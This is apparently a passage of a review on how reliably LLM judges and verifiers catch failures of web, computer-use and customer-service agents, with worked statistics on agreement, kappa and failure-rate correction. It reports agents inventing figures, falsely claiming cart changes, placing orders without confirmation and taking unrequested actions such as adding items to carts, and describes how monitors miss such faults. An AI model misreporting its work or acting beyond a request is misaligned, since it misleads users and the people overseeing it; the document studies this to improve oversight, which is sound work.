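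Side effects were even harder to detect. Lù and colleagues asked a judge built on GPT-4o mini to flag runs in which the agent had taken an unnecessary action that could have unintended consequences. It caught between 32% and 76% of them, depending on how much of the web page it could read, and about 93% of its warnings were false. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, so newer judges may do much better, but a judge's performance on the main task is clearly a poor guide to how well it detects side effects.

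### Newer judges of agent runs

Judges have since exceeded 70% precision. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports 82% precision on the same benchmark for a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models judged 292 of the runs with 77% to 89% precision.

The judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* raised many false alarms, accepting only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. If the 292 runs had about the same mix of successes and failures as the full test set, the judges must have caught more than 90% of the failures. So on this benchmark, newer judges are more likely to reject good work than to pass bad work. An operator could move the cut-off between pass and fail, though. GPT-5.6 with reasoning and Opus had AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.93, so they usually ranked failed runs as more suspect than successful ones. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports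 a similar AUROC of 0.935 for a judge trained to assess computer use.

Some apparent false alarms may be real failures. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had marked as successful and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. Only one person did this review, and the sample was small. But if the annotators marked too many runs as successful, strict judges are more accurate than they appear, and the lenient judges of 2025 missed more failures than the table shows.

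Longer tasks remain difficult for judges. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long runs by computer-use agents. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs a judge catches and the share of successful runs it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 80.9%, when it could use tools to inspect the run. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%, and in one case it accepted a run with a bad side effect, while GPT-5.5 rejected the same run.

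### A food-ordering agent

The lowest recall in any of these studies comes from a deployed product. *Catching One in Five* examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers product questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. The paper's three authors work for Lumivate, the company behind the system.

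In the study, a program played the customer. It picked a scenario, such as a large group order or a complicated diet, and talked to the agent for five to nine turns. An LLM judge then graded the conversation as pass or fail on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. Separately, an automatic release gate passed or failed each conversation.

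To find what the system missed, an analyst read the full conversations and tool calls. In a first batch of 31 conversations, the analyst found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had captured two of them (22%). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate had passed all 100 conversations, so it caught none of the 23, which puts the upper limit on its detection rate at about 14%. The "one in five" in the title is a rough estimate pooled from several batches.

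The two results aren't independent, because the 31 conversations in the first batch are also the first 31 in the second. The gate failed no conversations in the second batch. The paper attributes the two captured problems to the gate, but they presumably came from the system's separate log of low scores from the judge.

The paper sorts the problems by how much of the conversation someone has to read to notice them. Its main examples are below, with its own estimate of how well the judge catches each.

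| Fault | Needed to spot it | Judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes up a statistic | One turn | Medium |
| The agent replies in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| The agent gives a wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart | Low |
| The agent claims a false change to the cart | Several turns | Low |
| The agent orders without a clear "yes", or won't order after one | Several turns | Very low |
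| The agent stays in escalation mode after a "never mind" | Whole conversation | Almost never |
| The agent loses track of which order "confirm" refers to | Whole conversation | Almost never |

In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy they just remembered, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is safe depends on what the customer put in the cart earlier. A judge that grades the last reply for its tone will probably pass a cheerful confirmation. The refund run has the same kind of fault.

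The contrast is plausible and fits the weak results on omissions, but the last column contains ratings without supporting counts. The paper doesn't give recall separately for one-turn faults and faults spread across turns, so readers can't tell how large the difference is.

### A failure of judgement or of wiring

The authors conclude that the judge detected many of the problems but the system discarded its observations. On a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125. Using a keyword search, the authors found that 114 of these notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, the faults that spread across turns. But the rubric had no category for losing track of the cart or ignoring a safeguard, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 down under "brand voice". The rubric also had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers had found across all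 the batches.

The release gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. It didn't use the judge's scores. None of the 125 conversations with a bug note failed the gate. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned nothing.

The result was therefore 0 out of 23 because the gate ignored the judge, and even a perfect judge would have produced the same result. This is a serious failure for the operator, who would have seen a failure rate of 0% and could not have corrected it for missed cases without human review. But it is not evidence that language models are bad at finding faults in agent runs. The 2 out of 9 is somewhat better evidence about the judge, if those two did come from its scores, though the rubric did not cover many of the problems.

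This diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the judge is worst at faults spread across turns. If most of the judge's notes described such faults, it must have noticed at least some of them. The authors predict that adding rubric categories alone would help the judge label these faults correctly but wouldn't help it find many more, though they haven't tested this.

The evidence that the judge noticed the problems is also weaker than the paper suggests. The keyword search shows what the notes were about, but the paper doesn't check whether they were correct. In a separate test, two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 of them and the other in 9, and at least one annotator found a defect in 16, or 20%. The judge had written bug notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. If the two sets are comparable,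 most of its notes were about conversations in which neither annotator would have found a defect. Connecting the notes to the gate would then have blocked more than half of all conversations, many of them sound.

The annotators missed defects too. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but because defects were rare, Cohen's kappa was only 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.83). In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had found a real defect that the other had missed. A single analyst labeled the batch with 23 defects, so the review may well have missed others in that batch.

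The exact recall figures apply to one agent, one judge and one rubric, and the authors deliberately included many scenarios that produce faults spread across turns. Real customers would probably cause more of the simple faults, which the judge reportedly catches more often. The ordering study also gives no figure for how well this judge agreed with people about chat replies, so it can't show that a good agreement figure had misled anyone. The feedback study by Jain and colleagues can show high agreement and low recall in the same judges.

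## The view that a judge must be validated in each setting

The good results from the benchmark teams and the poor ones on programming feedback don't contradict each other, because the models, the material and the criteria were all different. The third view therefore treats any agreement figure as a fact about one judge on one kind of run, though it accepts that LLM judges can detect agent failures. The judge here includes the model, the prompt, the part of the run that the model sees and the definition of success. If a developer changes any of these, or uses the judge on different agents or tasks, the old figure may no longer hold.

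The main evidence comes from web agents, where three research teams tested the same judge one after another.

### One judge, three tests

The judge first appeared in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested a web-browsing agent on 643 tasks across 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Prices and listings change, so fewer than a quarter of the tasks had a stable correct answer, and a program couldn't check most of them. The team instead showed the task, the agent's answer and its screenshots to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, and asked whether the agent had succeeded.

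Three annotators labelled 300 of the runs after seeing every screenshot and action. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 85.3% of runs, with a kappa of 0.70, the same as the annotators' kappa with one another before they discussed their answers. When the judge saw only the last screenshot, agreement fell to 75.3%. Agreement also depended on the model used as judge, with a kappa of 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Claude 3 Opus. Each of the three judge models gave its highest success rate to the agent built on that same model. All the runs were short, because the team capped them at 15 steps.

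Other teams adopted this judge as the standard way to score agents on these tasks. The model it ran on, GPT-4V, has since been deprecated, so nobody can now run the exact judge that scored 85.3%. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses the judge for comparison with earlier results, but runs it on GPT-4o.

The second test came from *An Illusion of Progress?*, which questioned reports that new agents were completing nearly 90% of the WebVoyager tasks. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result could complete 51% of a sample of those tasks. The paper introduced its own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the same program completed only 22% of a sample from it. Six agents attempted the new tasks, and at least two people labeled each run. WebVoyager's judge agreed with these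 labels on 73.9% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 78.7% when it used o4-mini, a reasoning model.

The team found that the judge often accepted invented details in the agent's final answer as true and so passed failed runs. It also agreed with people less on longer runs, but they tested this only on OpenAI's Operator, which often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. Length probably isn't the main reason for the lower figure, because with GPT-4o, the judge agreed with people more often on Operator's runs (76.7%) than on any other agent's. Operator also succeeded most often, though, and a judge that passes too many runs will agree with people more often when the agent usually succeeds.

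The same team built a replacement called WebJudge. It lists the key requirements of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, keeps only the important ones, and judges the run from those screenshots and the list of actions. It never reads the agent's final answer. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and this agreement held up fairly well even on Operator runs of 80 steps.

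A Microsoft team later compared both judges with its own judge, the Universal Verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* introduces CUAVerifierBench, a test set of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table shows each judge's agreement with human labels, including kappa where the papers give it.

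| Runs | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager tasks (2024) | 85.3%, kappa 0.70 | | |
| Online-Mind2Web, six agents (2025) | 78.7% | 85.7% | |
| CUAVerifierBench, in-house (2026) | 67%, kappa 0.31 | 72%, kappa 0.44 | 81%, kappa 0.64 |
| CUAVerifierBench, outside (2026) | 48%, kappa 0.13 | 64%, kappa 0.26 | 88%, kappa 0.58 |

Across the rows, WebVoyager's judge ran on GPT-4V, then o4-mini, then GPT-4o for both 2026 sets. WebJudge used o4-mini throughout, so its column is more informative. WebJudge went from 85.7% to 64% on tasks from the same benchmark.

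WebVoyager's judge also missed a larger share of failures in 2026 than in 2024, passing 45% and 60% of the failed runs on the two 2026 sets. The WebVoyager paper doesn't report this rate for 2024, but its other figures imply that it was between 15% and 22%. On the same 2026 sets, WebJudge passed 22% and 40% of the failed runs, and the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8%.

### How the Universal Verifier works

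The Universal Verifier splits one judgement into many smaller ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. It writes a rubric from the user's request alone, before it reads the run. When the team had one prompt write and score the rubric together, the model tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had already done. The criteria mustn't overlap, so that one early mistake doesn't cost the agent points several times over, and they mustn't demand anything the user didn't ask for. An earlier version failed an agent for leaving out ticket prices and links that nobody had requested.
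2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few for each one. A crucial screen from the middle of a long run is then less likely to get lost.
3. It scores the criteria from the record of actions, then scores them again with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claimed. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, when the page it had visited gave 2.8%.
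4. It looks separately for side effects, since a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong. One user asked an agent to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in a shopping cart.
5. It gives two results. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, and the outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent stopped by a login page can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

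A run with 47 screenshots took about 65 calls to a model, compared with one call for WebVoyager's judge.

A rubric based only on the customer's request would miss the eligibility check that the refund agent skipped. The shop would have to add its own rules to the rubric and test the verifier again, because the published results cover only web tasks.

### Who agreed with whom

The Microsoft team concludes that its verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This claim is weaker than it looks, although on the outside set the verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57 at first and 0.53 later.

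The designer improved the verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments by checking it against the same 140 in-house runs, so the 0.64 on that set partly reflects how well the design fits its own development data.

The outside set avoids that problem, but its 0.58 uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The same annotators had also labelled each run before seeing them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* also compares one set of the verifier's verdicts with both sets of labels, and its rates give these counts.

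| | Labels before seeing the verdict | Labels after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs caught | 73 of 77 | 85 of 89 |
| Sound runs flagged | 18 of 29 | 6 of 17 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier agreed with the annotators' independent labels clearly less than the annotators agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure.

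Many of those changes were probably right. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the filters correctly, but the annotator had missed a cheaper car visible in the results. People may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation, and the study can't distinguish that from correcting a real mistake.

The uncertainty affects false alarms far more than missed failures. The verifier caught about 95% of failed runs under either set of labels, but it flagged 62% of sound runs under one set and 35% under the other. The evidence that it rarely passes a failed run is therefore stronger than the evidence that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

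### Putting a newer model in an older judge

The Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than those in the older judges, so its lead could have come from the model alone. To check, the team reran the older judges on GPT-5.2 and ran its own verifier on older models. These are the results on the in-house set.

| Judge and model | Kappa | Failed runs passed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
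| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

The team concludes that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, because the newer model raised the kappa of WebVoyager's judge only modestly and lowered WebJudge's. That is a reasonable reading of the kappas, but the rates of missed failures suggest that the model matters more. Giving WebVoyager's judge the newer model cut the share of failed runs it passed from 45% to 10%. Keeping GPT-4o and switching to the verifier's design cut it only to 36%.

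The judge's design mattered more on the outside set. WebVoyager's judge still passed 28% of failed runs there when it used GPT-5.2, while the Universal Verifier passed 8% with the same model. The team didn't report results for the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o on that set, so the full comparison is available only for the other one.

Changing the model also reversed the order of the two older judges. WebJudge had the higher kappa on both sets when each judge used its original model, but WebVoyager's judge had the higher kappa on both when they used GPT-5.2. A developer who picked WebJudge for its record and then upgraded the model would have ended up with the judge that had the lower kappa. This is some of the best support for the view that people need to validate the whole judge, including its model, and it doesn't depend on comparing figures between papers.

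### Judges that look for evidence themselves

The judges discussed so far read only the material they are given. A judge can also be an agent with tools that can open a file or query a database when the record of the run isn't enough to answer a question.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this view in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They gave three coding agents 55 tasks that involved building small AI programs. The tasks had 365 requirements in all, such as saving certain images to a named folder. Their judge could map a project's files, find the ones a requirement referred to and read them. Three experts spent 86.5 hours labelling the same work and discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

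The agent judge matched the experts' consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements, depending on which coding agent it was judging. A plain LLM judge ranged from 60% to 84%. Its 84% came from judging the coding agent that met the fewest requirements, where it rejected nearly everything. Rejecting every requirement would have scored 78% on that agent, and Zhuge and colleagues warn that agreement rates are misleading in such cases. On the other two agents, rejecting everything would have scored 55% and 57%, and the plain judge scored 65% and 60%. On the agent where the plain judge did worst, a stripped-down version of the agent judge scored 65%, and it reached 90% once it could map, read and locate files.

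The models in that study are now old, but the direction of the errors is still useful to know. The plain coding judge wrongly rejected good work, while WebVoyager's judge wrongly accepted bad work. A developer who knew only that "LLM judges are too lenient" would have made the coding judge stricter when it was already too strict.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phones and computers. Its verifier starts after the agent has finished. If the verifier has access to the machine, it can take screenshots, read files and query databases, but it can't change anything. Unlike the Universal Verifier, it explores the application before writing its list of requirements, to find out, for example, where a notes app stores its files.

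Fixed rules then determine what counts as proof. The agent's claim that it has finished can suggest where to look but can't confirm anything. A requirement counts as met if a lasting record, such as a saved file, supports it, and as unmet if two separate checks contradict it. If a mandatory requirement remains undecided and none has clearly failed, the verifier abstains.

The team tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using each benchmark's checking program for the reference labels. The simple judge in this table received only the request and the final screenshot. Both judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

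| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, simple judge | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, VeriCUA | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Failed runs passed, simple judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| VeriCUA abstained | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| VeriCUA's accuracy when it decided | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

The overall accuracy figures count every abstention as a "failed" verdict. This raises VeriCUA's accuracy where most runs fail, as on ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded only 23.7% of the time. An operator would still need someone to review the undecided runs, which are up to three in ten. Some of the false passes may have been correct verdicts. According to Sun and colleagues, the benchmark's own program was wrong in about 18 of the 28 false passes it counted on OSWorld.

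Gathering evidence helped less when the verifier had only a recording of the run. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 80% to 84% for three other judges, two of which the team had simplified. A judge that makes a single model call, reported in an appendix, reached 87.0% with the same Gemini model as VeriCUA and 89.7% with Claude Opus 4.8.

VeriCUA's advantage was larger on a subset of 284 hard runs, where it scored 70.4% and the single-call Gemini judge scored 57.0%. But Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on those runs with one call. VeriCUA also processed about ten times as much text per recording as its three rivals combined. Its stronger results come from settings where it could inspect the machine, so a developer whose judge sees only recordings can't assume the same benefit.

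### Did the judges get worse, or did the test change?

WebVoyager's judge scored well in one setting and worse in others, but the change of setting may not explain the drop, because almost everything else changed too.

Each team that retested an older judge was presenting its own replacement, and the replacement won every time. This can bias the comparison even when everyone acts in good faith, because a team knows its own judge well, improves it on runs like those in the test, and has less reason to get the best out of a rival. WebJudge led on its own team's benchmark, then lost by a wide margin on runs that another team chose.

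The definition of success also changed. The Microsoft team's annotators followed the team's own guidelines, under which a run can fail because of an unrequested side effect or an invented detail. WebVoyager's judge had no such instructions, so if it passed a run in which the agent completed the task but also added something to a cart, that verdict may have been correct under the instructions it did have.

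Annotators also revised some labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, which changed about 12 of the 106 outside runs from success to failure. These revisions explain at most about 11 points of the older judges' lower agreement. WebJudge's agreement fell by 22 points between the two tests on Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the revisions can't explain the whole drop. The rest could come from the new agent, the stricter definition or the choice of runs.

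Differences in kappa between settings can also be misleading, because kappa depends on the share of runs that succeeded. For WebVoyager's judge, kappa fell from 0.31 on the in-house set to 0.13 on the outside set. Nearly all of this drop comes from the mix of runs, since 58% of the in-house runs had succeeded, compared with 16% of the outside runs. If the judge had made errors at its outside rates on a set with the in-house mix, its kappa would have been about 0.30.

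These objections don't explain all of the evidence. Even with the same model, WebJudge was too strict on one set of runs and too lenient on another. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that, on the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with o4-mini passed 33% of one agent's WebArena runs, while experts passed 55%. On the outside set of CUAVerifierBench, it passed about 51 of 106 runs, while annotators passed 17. Differences in labelling surely contributed to this reversal, but 12 revised labels are too few to explain it.

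The VeriCUA study holds more factors constant. With the same judge and human labels from the same dataset, accuracy fell from 87% on the full set to 70% on the hard runs, and the accuracy of the single-call judges fell by about 20 points or more. Some drop was expected because those runs were chosen for their difficulty, but its size shows that average accuracy is a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy for a developer whose runs are mostly hard.

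There are good grounds for the claim that agreement figures don't carry over safely, but the evidence on why is much weaker. We can't tell from these studies how much of WebJudge's decline came from the agent, the tasks, the labels or the definition of success. Developers need to know which changes matter, because if every new model, agent or website counted as a new setting, they would have to keep labelling and would lose much of the saving from using a judge. The comparison on GPT-5.2 suggests that a new model does matter, but none of these papers offers a rule for the other changes.

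## What an agreement figure says about catching failures

Part of the dispute between the three views is arithmetic. An agreement figure combines a judge's recall on failures with its specificity, the share of sound runs it accepts. The agent's failure rate determines how much each one counts.

Suppose a judge catches 20% of failed runs and accepts 99% of sound ones. If it checks 1,000 runs by an agent that fails 10% of the time, it flags 20 of the 100 failed runs and 9 of the 900 sound ones.

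### Agreement

Write b for the base rate of failure, r for recall and s for specificity. The judge is right when it flags a failed run or accepts a sound one, so

agreement = b × r + (1 − b) × s

The invented judge's agreement with the truth is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.911, or 91.1%. It scores this high despite missing four out of five failures because 90% of the runs are sound. A judge that passed every run would score 90%.

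The table shows the same judge at other failure rates, with its kappa.

| Runs that fail | Agreement, invented judge | Agreement, judge that passes everything | Kappa, invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 27.9% | 10.0% | 0.05 |

If fewer than about 5% of runs fail, the invented judge's false alarms outnumber the failures it catches. It then agrees with the truth less often than a judge that passes every run, so a team choosing between them by agreement would pick the judge that catches no failures.

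When most runs fail, agreement mainly reflects recall. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with human annotators on 50 answers from web agents. Both were given the correct answers, and they agreed on 48 of the 50. The annotators marked 43 answers as wrong, and the judge caught 42 of those, so the 96% agreement reflects high recall. The false-alarm rate is much less certain because only seven answers were correct. The judge rejected one of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 51%. If the true rate is one in seven and the agent fails 10% of the time, more than half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

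### Kappa

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can also be written in terms of recall and specificity. Let f be the share of runs the judge flags:

f = b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

Chance agreement is b × f + (1 − b) × (1 − f). Putting this and the agreement formula into the definition of kappa and simplifying gives

κ = 2b(1 − b)(r + s − 1) / (b + f − 2bf)

The invented judge flags 2.9% of runs when 10% fail, so its kappa is 0.0342 / 0.1232, or about 0.28. A judge that passes everything has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the numerator, and therefore kappa, zero. A low kappa can thus reveal a judge that misses failures, and a kappa of 0.28 beside 91% agreement should make a reader suspicious. The critics' complaint applies more to raw agreement than to kappa.

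But kappa doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. At a 10% failure rate, a judge that caught 80% of failures and flagged 26% of sound runs would also have a kappa of 0.28. An operator who wanted to stop bad refunds might well prefer it to the invented judge.

Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, as it did for WebVoyager's judge. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those 53 shared ratings were "yes", and 0.77 when they were split 27 to 26 between "yes" and "no".

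If a paper reports agreement, kappa and the base rate, readers can usually solve these equations for recall and specificity. They can't when exactly half the runs failed, because chance agreement is then 50% whatever the judge does, so kappa adds no information to the agreement figure.

### Rankings and pass marks

Agreement on which of two replies is better doesn't involve a pass mark. Suppose the invented judge scores each run from 0 to 100 and passes those that score 50 or more. Its scores for the 1,000 runs are as follows.

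| Score | Failed runs | Sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 20 | 9 |
| 50 to 59 | 60 | 81 |
| 60 or more | 20 | 810 |

The judge prefers run A to run B if A's score is higher, meaning that S(A) − S(B) is positive. Adding a constant c to every score leaves this difference unchanged:

(S(A) + c) − (S(B) + c) = S(A) − S(B)

So every preference stays the same, and so does the judge's agreement with human preferences. But the pass or fail verdicts change, because adding c to the scores has the same effect as lowering the pass mark by c. If the judge took 10 points off every run, it would flag 80 of the 100 failed runs and 90 of the 900 sound ones, raising its recall from 20% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. If it added enough points instead, it would pass every failed run, even if it ranked all the sound runs above them.

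We learn even less than this from chat comparisons, because both replies answer the same question. A judge could add a different constant to both replies' scores for each question and still prefer the same replies. Its agreement with people would stay the same even if its scores weren't comparable across tasks. In that case, no single pass mark would work well.

Preference agreement still has some use, because no pass mark will help if a judge can't tell a better run from a worse one. If the judge can tell them apart, a developer can choose the mark using a sample of labelled runs.

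*UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well four LLM judges spot replies that violate human rights, and found that adding examples to the prompt shifted the judges' pass marks without always improving agreement. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Without examples, Fanar had 14 to 20 misses per false alarm, and adding examples lowered that ratio to about five. These ratios also depend on how many violations the test contained.

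Jain and colleagues found that some models with high Chatbot Arena ratings rarely rejected invalid programming feedback. Like the study by Kamoi and colleagues, this is only indirect evidence about preference agreement, because people rated the models' own replies rather than their judgments.

### Easy and subtle faults

So far the invented judge has had one fixed recall. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of easy faults, such as a crash, and 10% of subtle ones, such as the refund agent's skipped eligibility check. If one failure in eight is easy, its overall recall is

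0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.20

If seven in eight are easy, its recall is 0.80. The judge hasn't changed, and neither has its skill on either kind of fault.

Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting it in 1978, when they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for instance with the severity of the disease. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* gives evidence of it from tissue samples examined for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants that found the measure of accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients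 who had symptoms.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) add in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. Benchmarks often test judges on agents that fail most of their tasks, while a company is more likely to deploy an agent that usually succeeds. If the medical pattern holds for agents, a judge will miss a larger share of failures in deployment than in the benchmark. Nobody has shown that it does, but it is plausible because developers tend to fix the obvious faults first, leaving those that are harder to detect.

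*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J over agreement and kappa because it doesn't depend on the base rate. J is recall plus specificity minus one. For the invented judge, it is 0.19 in every row of the first table because recall and specificity stay the same. But if a different mix of faults raised recall from 0.20 to 0.80, J would rise to 0.79. J also gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a judge with a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.20 would also have a J of 0.19.

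### Correcting the reported failure rate

An operator may mainly want to know how often the agent fails. The invented judge flags 2.9% of runs when the true rate is 10%, but someone who knows its recall and specificity can correct the figure. Rearranging the formula for f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

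b = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed this correction for LLM judges. For the invented judge, it gives (0.029 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.019 / 0.19 = 10%, the true rate.

Now suppose the operator uses the judge's recall from another setting, where most faults were easy to spot and the judge caught 80% of all faults. The same calculation gives 0.019 / 0.79, or 2.4%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the method needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application in question.

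Small errors in specificity matter even more when failures are rare. If the operator used a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the estimated failure rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and at 0.97 it would be negative. People would have to label about 400 sound runs to estimate specificity to within one percentage point.

No correction is possible for a judge that flags nothing, because it reports a 0% failure rate whether the agent fails on 1% of runs or all of them. Its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. The same problem affects a judge that flags 5% of runs at random, since it flags failed and sound runs equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the general rule that the estimator fails when sensitivity (recall) equals one minus specificity. *Catching One in Five* recommends that developers report either a judge's recall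 or a corrected failure rate, but no correction could have worked for its own release gate, which failed none of 220 conversations.

A raw failure rate can also look right by accident. In the feedback study, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback would report a rate of 5.6%, only two points too low, even though it would miss three-quarters of the invalid feedback and two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

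Jain and colleagues built their own correction on the same equation. They fitted it to 14 judges and 14 feedback-writing models at once, using human labels for some of the models. When they used labels for five of the six models that people had assessed, their estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

The 1.2-point error is less impressive because most of the models were about equally good. Based on the paper's figures, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's recall and specificity don't vary much with the model that wrote the feedback, which the team calls "a strong assumption".

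Correcting the rate doesn't identify individual failures either. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. The team's best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges did, caught only 31%.

### Using labels from the same runs

More recent work avoids relying on recall measured on other data by having people label some of the runs under evaluation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference (PPI). In PPI, people label a random sample of the runs. The developer measures the gap between the judge's failure rate and the human one on that sample, then corrects the judge's rate on the remaining runs by the same amount.

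In an average sample, people would mark 10% of runs as failed and the hypothetical judge would flag 2.9%. The developer would add the 7.1-point difference to the judge's overall 2.9% and get 10%. This correction doesn't require a separate estimate of recall. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail. They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to the other chatbot in each pair, with human votes for a random 10% of comparisons.

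The judges were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In some cases, the 90% confidence intervals from their raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

But the judges appear to have added very little. The 10% samples contained only about 41 to 49 human votes, and the usual formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from those votes alone.

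At a 10% failure rate, the paper's formulas imply that even an unlimited number of the invented judge's verdicts would make 200 human labels only as informative as about 226. A judge with 95% recall and 95% specificity would make them as informative as about 500.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the ones being evaluated, and they leave systematic differences between the two to future work. If a developer has people review only the runs that look suspicious, or reuses labels from an older agent, the guarantee no longer applies.

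Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a related problem, which is how to show that a failure rate is below some limit. They translate the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag runs if the agent were right at that limit:

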